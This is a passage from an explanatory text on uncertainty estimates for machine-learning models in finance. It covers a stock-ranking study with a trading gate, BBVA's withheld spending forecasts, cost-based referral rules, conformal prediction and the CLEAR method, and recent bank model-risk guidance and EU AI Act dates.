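The bound is correct, but it doesn't show how large δ is in a real market. Past returns are often among the inputs, so a change in how returns behave should eventually alter the inputs too. Even if a detector is weak, δ may not be small, because the scores may have discarded useful information.

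### Sanderink's evidence

The data cover up to 100 American companies connected with artificial intelligence, from February 2016 to February 2025. The model ranks them by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. It uses gradient-boosted trees rather than a neural network. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A second model predicts how far each stock's actual rank will be from its forecast rank. This method is a version of DEUP, which predicts errors directly from held-out records.

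Sanderink tested whether the predicted errors, combined across stocks, could identify days on which the ranking failed. The combined errors had an AUROC of about 0.55 over the whole period. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, scored 0.449, no better than guessing. An index built mainly from how well the model had recently ranked stocks scored 0.721 (95 per cent interval 0.671 to 0.775).

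The same method of combining scores had an AUROC of 0.955 on groups of 10,000 photographs when the new photographs were visibly corrupted. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Identical photographs have identical scores, so this second result was inevitable and illustrates the bound without testing it.

An index of past success can only be calculated once outcomes are known, which takes 20 trading days here. Sanderink also tried a monitor that checks the ranking before the 20 days are over. It had an AUROC of 0.796 and gave warnings a median of 25 trading days earlier than the index.

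### A gate and a cap

Sanderink's proposal has two levels. A gate stops all trading when the index of recent success is too low, which happened on 47 per cent of days. On the remaining days, a cap cuts holdings by 30 per cent in the 15 per cent of stocks with the highest predicted errors.

The cap is deliberately mild because the predicted errors were highest for the stocks with the strongest forecasts (a median rank correlation of 0.616). Reducing every holding in proportion to its predicted error would have shrunk the most promising positions.

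This correlation comes at least partly from the way the study measures errors. Suppose returns are unpredictable, so that every actual rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A stock with a forecast rank of 1 then has an average error of 0.5, twice the 0.25 of a stock with a forecast rank of 0.5. Sanderink subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric part, but that estimate is the same for all stocks on a given date, so subtracting it doesn't remove the difference between them. As with DEUP in the crusher example, the result partly measures randomness, although the study calls it epistemic.

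The gate did not improve risk-adjusted returns. Over the whole period, the policy with the gate and the cap had a Sharpe ratio of 1.877, against 2.730 for trading every day with equal weights. In a set of crisis periods, it reduced the largest loss only from 7.4 to 6.7 per cent. The index detects bad days better than chance, but acting on it seems to have cost more than it saved.

### Whether the findings conflict

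Allena compares stocks on the same date, under the same relation between inputs and returns. Standard errors are useful for this if they are larger for stocks with less accurate forecasts. Sanderink tests whether that relation has changed between dates. If it has, the standard errors can still rank the stocks by how well the old data determined their forecasts, without showing that all the forecasts are out of date. Both findings can therefore be true. Agreement among the networks in the simulated hedging markets was similarly a good sign in one market and a bad sign in another.

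Allena's standard errors doubled in crises, but this isn't necessarily regime detection. The inputs were unusual at those times, so δ was well above zero and the bound allows the standard errors to rise. Crises and model failures also don't always coincide. In Sanderink's data, the ranking had little or no value in 2021 and 2024, with no warning from volatility, and the VIX rule would have stopped trading in three profitable periods.

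The studies seem to disagree about individual positions. Allena finds gains from dropping uncertain stocks, while Sanderink advises against reducing holdings in proportion to uncertainty. Much of this disagreement comes from their different measures. Allena divides the forecast by its standard error, which favours strong forecasts, while Sanderink's rank error penalizes them. Liao and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard error from the forecast, so a strong forecast can keep most of its weight even if somewhat uncertain.

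### Trading costs and repeated tests

Selecting a small group of stocks every month requires a lot of trading. With equal weights, the turnover of Allena's confident portfolio was 181 per cent a month, compared with 124 per cent for the ordinary one. Allena approximates the trading cost as half a per cent of turnover, which reduces the monthly return from 3.61 to 2.71 per cent for the confident portfolio and from 2.52 to 1.90 per cent for the ordinary one. With value weights, the returns after costs are 1.27 and 0.80 per cent. (Allena's text appears to swap two of these figures.) The confident portfolio still has the higher return, but a flat rate understates the cost of trading shares in small firms. Allena's network was most confident about those firms, although the strategy still had an advantage when the study excluded the smallest ones.

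Short sellers also pay fees to borrow shares. Liao and colleagues cite research that found many known trading patterns unprofitable after these fees. Their own results appear to exclude trading costs, and they leave testing whether forecasts exceed those costs to future work. Buying the 100 stocks with the best significant forecasts among all firms earned a hypothetical 67 per cent a year, which no large fund could expect to match.

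Repeated testing on the same history is harder to correct for. If researchers try 20 worthless strategies, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent. Liao and colleagues correct for false selections among the many stocks tested in one month, but not for the many predictors and strategies that other researchers have tried on the same prices. They acknowledge that their characteristics were particularly successful during the period they tested, and advise comparing strategies with each other instead of relying on the level of returns. This advice is sensible because two portfolios based on the same network share this advantage. But the comparison doesn't help with choices such as the confidence level, which a real investor in 1983 would have had to make without seeing the results.

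Sanderink took more precautions, fixing the rules and pass marks before looking at any data from 2024 onwards. The stock ranking failed, with a median rank correlation of 0.017 between forecast and actual returns against a required 0.04. Another weakness is that Sanderink applied a list of companies compiled later to all earlier dates, including years when nobody could have known which companies would count as AI stocks. In the final comparison of trading policies, the Sharpe ratio was 0.925 with the gate and 1.650 without it, but the comparison covers only five complete months, and a Sharpe ratio estimated from five months has a standard error of about 1.6.

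## Referral rules and limits in a bank

Sanderink's gate stops all trading at once. A bank that handles thousands of small cases a day can instead decide for each one whether to rely on a network's output. If a forecast is uncertain, the bank can withhold it, pass the case to an employee, or limit the money that depends on the forecast.

### Hiding uncertain forecasts in a banking app

The Spanish bank BBVA has an app that forecasts what a customer will spend next month in categories such as groceries. In 2018 it was available to 5 million customers. In *Uncertainty Modelling in Deep Networks*, Brando, Rodríguez-Serrano and colleagues (2018) wanted the app to show only reliable forecasts, because they considered a wrong forecast much worse than a missing one.

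They trained networks on 2 million series of monthly amounts and tested them on another million. One network predicts the amount m, and a second predicts a scale b, the typical size of the error. The two train together to minimize the average of

|y − m| / b + log b

This loss corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors than a bell curve. Errors count in proportion to their size instead of their squared size, so one odd month has less influence. The best b for many records with similar inputs is their average absolute error.

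The app would show a forecast only if b was below a threshold. To compare thresholds, the researchers varied the threshold across its whole range and recorded the average error of the forecasts that remained. The table gives this error in money. The random forest, an average of many decision trees, was the method BBVA already used.

| Method and ranking | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 99.5% kept | All kept |
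|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, ranked by b | 5.0 | 15.2 | 41.1 | 149 | 218 |
| Dropout network, ranked by spread between passes | 16.1 | 29.5 | 64.9 | 162 | 208 |
| Random forest, ranked by past variance | 11.7 | 25.2 | 66.9 | 177 | 232 |
| Always forecasting zero, ranked by past variance | 37.0 | 67.8 | 154 | 429 | 504 |

Brando and colleagues wanted a threshold that would keep the error under control, and were mostly interested in keeping less than half of the forecasts, but they don't report a final value. The least certain 0.5% of the best network's forecasts caused about a third of its total error, so even a very lenient threshold helps a lot.

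The last row shows that the error falls partly because the amounts are smaller. If the forecast is always zero, the error equals the amount spent, so the average amount was 37 for the quarter of series with the least variance, compared with 504 for all series. Relative to these amounts, the random forest's error fell only from 46 to 32 per cent. The study doesn't give the average amounts for the ranking by b, so the same correction isn't possible for the best network. Such a threshold tends to hide large, irregular bills, which might be the ones customers most want to be warned about.

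The best network also wasn't the most accurate overall. A plain network had an average error of 193 on all forecasts, but 23.5 on the half with the lowest past variance. A bank that plans to withhold forecasts should therefore compare models' errors on the share of forecasts it expects to keep.

The scale b estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and here it ranked forecasts better than the disagreement between dropout passes did. Brando and colleagues attribute this to the millions of short, erratic series. They also acknowledge that their method can't deal with "unknown unknowns".

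### When to refer a case

A loan application needs a decision even if the network is unsure, so the bank has to refer it to someone. Suppose a wrong decision costs 400 and a human review costs 20. If the network's decision has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs 400p on average. If the reviewer always gets it right, referring the case costs 20. Referral is cheaper when

400p > 20, or p > 5 per cent

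Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer has a probability h of being wrong about the same case, referring it costs 20 + 400h, and the rule becomes

p − h > 5 per cent

Suppose the network has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about each of two applicants. The first works for a firm that may close, and the reviewer knows no more about that than the network does. The second has an unusual contract that the reviewer understands, so a review reduces the chance of error to 4 per cent. Accepting the network's decision costs 80 on average in both cases. Referral adds 20 for the review, so the average cost is 20 + 80 = 100 for the first applicant and 20 + 16 = 36 for the second. Although the total uncertainty is the same for both, referral saves money only when the reviewer can reduce that uncertainty.

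The two possible mistakes may also have different costs. If approving a loan that defaults costs 400 and refusing a good customer costs 100, a bank with perfect reviewers should approve when the probability of default is below 5 per cent, refuse when it is above 80 per cent, and refer everything in between.

### Error against the share of cases kept

The BBVA table gives an error curve for selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases where its uncertainty is lowest. Adding the two costs to this curve shows how many cases the model should answer. Suppose a bank has 1,000 cases in five equal groups, the model's error probabilities for the groups are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 per cent, and the bank's reviewers make no mistakes.

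| Cases the network decides | Wrong decisions | Average error | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 800 | 16,000 | 16,800 |
| 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 2,400 | 12,000 | 14,400 |
| 600 | 14 | 2.3% | 5,600 | 8,000 | 13,600 |
| 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 12,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | 28,000 | 0 | 28,000 |

The total is lowest at 600 cases, as the 5 per cent rule implies. The average error among those cases is only 2.3 per cent, because the rule applies to each case separately. A manager who instead kept adding cases until the average reached 5 per cent would let the network decide about 867, at a total cost of 20,000. In BBVA's results, likewise, the best network's average error was 41 with 75 per cent of forecasts kept, but 93 for the forecasts between the 50 and 75 per cent marks.

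### What miscalibration costs

The rule requires accurate probabilities of error. If the confidence indicator always shows a third of the true probability, the fourth group appears to have an error probability of 2.7 per cent instead of 8 per cent. The bank then refers only the last group, and its total cost rises from 13,600 to 16,000. If the indicator shows three times the true probability, the second group appears to have an error probability of 6 per cent. The bank then refers all but the first group, and its total cost is 16,800.

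The indicator still ranks the cases correctly in both examples, so the bank can fix the problem by comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes and moving the threshold (to 1.7 per cent in the first example). Moving the threshold cannot correct a wrong ranking. A team that reviews a fixed number of cases needs only the ranking, provided its reviewers are equally good at judging every case.

This check is particularly difficult for lenders because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so they have outcomes only for people they approved. A bank can collect the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but this leads to some extra defaults.

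### Split conformal prediction

A bank can also get a guarantee without trusting the indicator's stated size. Split conformal prediction, which Dubey and colleagues used for their amplitude intervals, can provide this guarantee for a 90 per cent interval.

1. The bank sets aside some records, say 99, and trains the network on the rest.
2. For each of the 99 calibration records, it computes a score, such as the absolute error divided by b.
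3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n records and a permitted miss rate α, it takes number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, the interval contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 2.3 and the network forecasts 200 with b = 30, the interval is 200 ± 69, or 131 to 269.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any b and any error distribution. If b is useless, coverage is still right, but the intervals are wider than necessary. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, therefore recommend judging these methods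 mainly by the size of their sets.

With few records, the guarantee may hold only because the interval is infinite. A 95 per cent interval from 15 records, for example, would need the 16th smallest score, which doesn't exist. A finite interval at this level needs at least 19 records.

In classification, the method tests each label and returns those that pass. A loan application might get the set {repays}, {defaults} or both. If the bank refers only the applications with both labels, the error rate among the rest can exceed 5 per cent even at 95 per cent coverage. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applications get both labels and 600 get one. At 95 per cent coverage, 50 sets omit the true outcome. A set with both labels always contains it, so all 50 errors are among the 600 applications with one label, an error rate of 8.3 per cent. Under the costs above, the bank should have referred more cases.

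### Subgroups and shifts

The coverage guarantee holds on average over all customers. In an invented medical example from Bellotti and Zhao, overall coverage is 89.5 per cent, close to the target of 90, but it is 94 per cent for men and 85 per cent for women. The usual remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate cut-off for each group from that group's calibration records.

They tested this on American income data. The ordinary method covered a majority subgroup more often than required and two minority subgroups far too rarely. The Mondrian version came close to the target for all three, but its prediction sets were larger. The example is less clear evidence about ethnic bias because the researchers also defined the subgroups by income, which the network was meant to predict. The majority subgroup was older white women with incomes below 70,000 dollars, and the minority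 subgroups were Black women and Asian men with incomes of at least 140,000 dollars. Some of the poor coverage may reflect how rare high incomes are.

Separate cut-offs also work only for groups defined in advance, and each group needs enough records. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) instead controls a weighted average of the groups' risks that gives rare groups more weight than an ordinary average does. This avoids useless intervals for tiny groups, but low risks in other groups can still offset a high risk in one. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input from finite data unless it returns infinite intervals.

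A shift in the data breaks exchangeability, so the average coverage guarantee no longer holds. If errors follow a Laplace distribution and all of them grow by half in a recession, intervals that had 90 per cent coverage would cover only 78 per cent of outcomes. Bellotti and Zhao also describe a lender that builds a credit score on existing cardholders, who are mostly older men, and applies it to younger applicants with a higher proportion of women.

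They suggest using the guarantee as an alarm, since coverage that stays well below its target is evidence that the data have changed. This is sound, but a lender can't measure coverage until it knows who repaid, which may take years. It can see the size of the prediction sets immediately, but that size depends only on the inputs, so by Sanderink's bound it can't reveal a change that leaves the inputs the same.

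Bellotti and Zhao also expect unusual inputs to get larger prediction sets, but this depends on the score. The cut-off is the same for everyone, so if b is small for an unfamiliar customer, the interval is narrow too.

### Scaling the two parts separately

CLEAR, a method from Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, adds an epistemic part so that intervals can widen where data are scarce. The interval is

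prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width)

In the main experiments, the epistemic width comes from refitting a model on 100 resampled copies of the training data. For the aleatoric width, a second model learns the range of the first model's errors at each input. The software then tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁. For each ratio, it finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which for 95 per cent intervals is proportional to

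width + 40 × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Azizi and colleagues tested CLEAR on 17 public regression data sets, with ten random splits of each. The table shows how much worse the single-part methods were than CLEAR on average, after each was calibrated separately.

| Method | Extra width | Extra quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part only | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Aleatoric part only, fitted to the outcomes | 28.3% | 34.4% |
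| Aleatoric part only, fitted to the errors | 3% | 9.4% |

Most of the advantage over the usual aleatoric method therefore comes from fitting the range to the errors, which both CLEAR and the method in the last row do. Adding an epistemic part gives a further, smaller gain. These experiments used decision trees and additive models. With neural networks, CLEAR's intervals were 28.6 per cent narrower than those of an ensemble and 13.4 per cent narrower than those of a network trained to predict ranges.

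For their main results, Azizi and colleagues also use the same held-out data to choose the ratio and set the coverage, so the exact conformal guarantee doesn't apply to those results. They report similar trends when they used separate data for the two steps.

They suggest that the fitted ratio can show which kind of uncertainty dominates. They varied the number of characteristics recorded for each house and the amount of training data, using sales in Ames, Iowa.

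| Training data | Epistemic part divided by aleatoric part |
|---|---|
| 2 characteristics | 0.03 |
| All characteristics | 7.7 |
| All characteristics, half of the sales | 14.1 |
| All characteristics, a fifth of the sales | 250 |

The ratio changes in the expected direction, because omitting characteristics makes prices look more random and omitting sales leaves more doubt about the function. Its size is harder to believe. In the last row, the aleatoric part makes up only 0.4 per cent of the interval, although removing sales from the training data can't make house prices less random. The fitted γ₂/γ₁ was also the highest value the software tried, 100. CLEAR sets the ratio to give good intervals, and if both estimates are large for the same houses, either can account for most of the interval's width. A bank can use the combined interval without treating its two parts as measurements of the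 two uncertainties.

### An action for each source

A bank that wants to reduce its errors, and not only to state their size, has to know where they come from.

| Source | Example | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Applicants misstate their income | Check payslips |
| Stochastic target | A borrower loses her job | Hold reserves, lend less or charge more |
| Model uncertainty | Few records of a common type of loan | Collect more records of that type |
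| Out-of-support input | The first applicants from a new trade | Refer, use a simple rule or make small trial loans |

Confusing noise with random outcomes has a cost that is easy to miss. If the bank mistakes misstated incomes for bad luck, it holds reserves year after year for errors that checking a payslip would have removed. The payslip serves the same purpose as the second gauge in the quarry example.

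If the bank mistakes randomness for ignorance, it pays reviewers to study cases they can't predict any better, like the applicant whose employer may close. It may also buy more data of the same kind, which won't narrow the forecast much.

The opposite mistake, treating all uncertainty as random, can be far more dangerous. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans and its network gives each a 2 per cent chance of default. The bank expects 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so a reserve for 240 defaults looks generous. But if these borrowers are unlike those in the training data and the true chance is 3 per cent, the bank should expect 300 defaults, and the reserve is too small. Like the shared errors of the amplitude networks, this error doesn't average out over many loans. Real defaults also rise together in a recession, which makes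 both problems worse.

A bank can't always collect new data. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2023), in *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance*, point out that financial markets provide only one history, in which periods of stress are rare. A bank can learn about a new group of customers by making trial loans, but it has no similar way to collect data on a market crash. For periods of stress, it has to rely on smaller positions or on a simpler model whose assumptions it understands.

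Falling back on a simple rule may reduce accuracy only slightly. Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison by Ruf and Wang in which a fixed rule hedged call options with 0.9 times the Black–Scholes delta and put options, which give the right to sell, with 1.1 times. With daily trading, the rule did better than 14 of 16 other models, including all the supervised neural networks. The test covered single periods without trading costs, so it doesn't establish how well the rule would do in practice.

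The usual estimates of the two parts are often entangled, so a bank shouldn't choose an action from them alone. It can also test the action directly. To estimate p − h, it can have reviewers decide a random sample of the cases where the network is uncertain, without seeing the network's decisions, and then compare both sets of decisions with the outcomes. Only cases with known outcomes can be used, which again excludes refused loans. The bank can also check payslips for a few hundred applicants to find out how much of the error comes from misstated incomes.

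### What supervisors require

For 15 years, American supervisors judged banks' models by the guidance letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter listed "higher uncertainty about inputs and assumptions" among the factors that increase model risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

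The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) but covers other AI models, so it would apply to a network that scores loans.

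Some of the agencies' advice addresses particular sources of error, though they don't ask banks to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They count poor input data as part of a model's inherent risk, and warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. They also advise banks to assess risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions, as the members of an ensemble do. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest controls such as limiting its use and monitoring it more closely. For a model that no longer performs as expected, they mention overlays, which are adjustments to its output.

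The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the banking agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the OCC had issued a framework to help examiners review such systems, and that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

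In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, applies to firms with permission to calculate their required capital with their own models. It took effect on 17 May 2024, and the regulator had updated it by August 2026. The 2023 version's five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants. None is about separating kinds of uncertainty. A software vendor's summary, KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23 — Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*, lists restrictions on use and adjustments to model output among the mitigants.

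The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and providers must state in the instructions that level and the metrics they used. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems, and the earlier date applies to credit scoring.

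Article 15 doesn't require a decomposition either. Bellotti and Zhao suggest that conformal prediction could help a firm show regulators that its uncertainty estimates are reliable. A lender that does this should report coverage for separate groups of applicants as well as the average, and repeat the check as new outcomes arrive.
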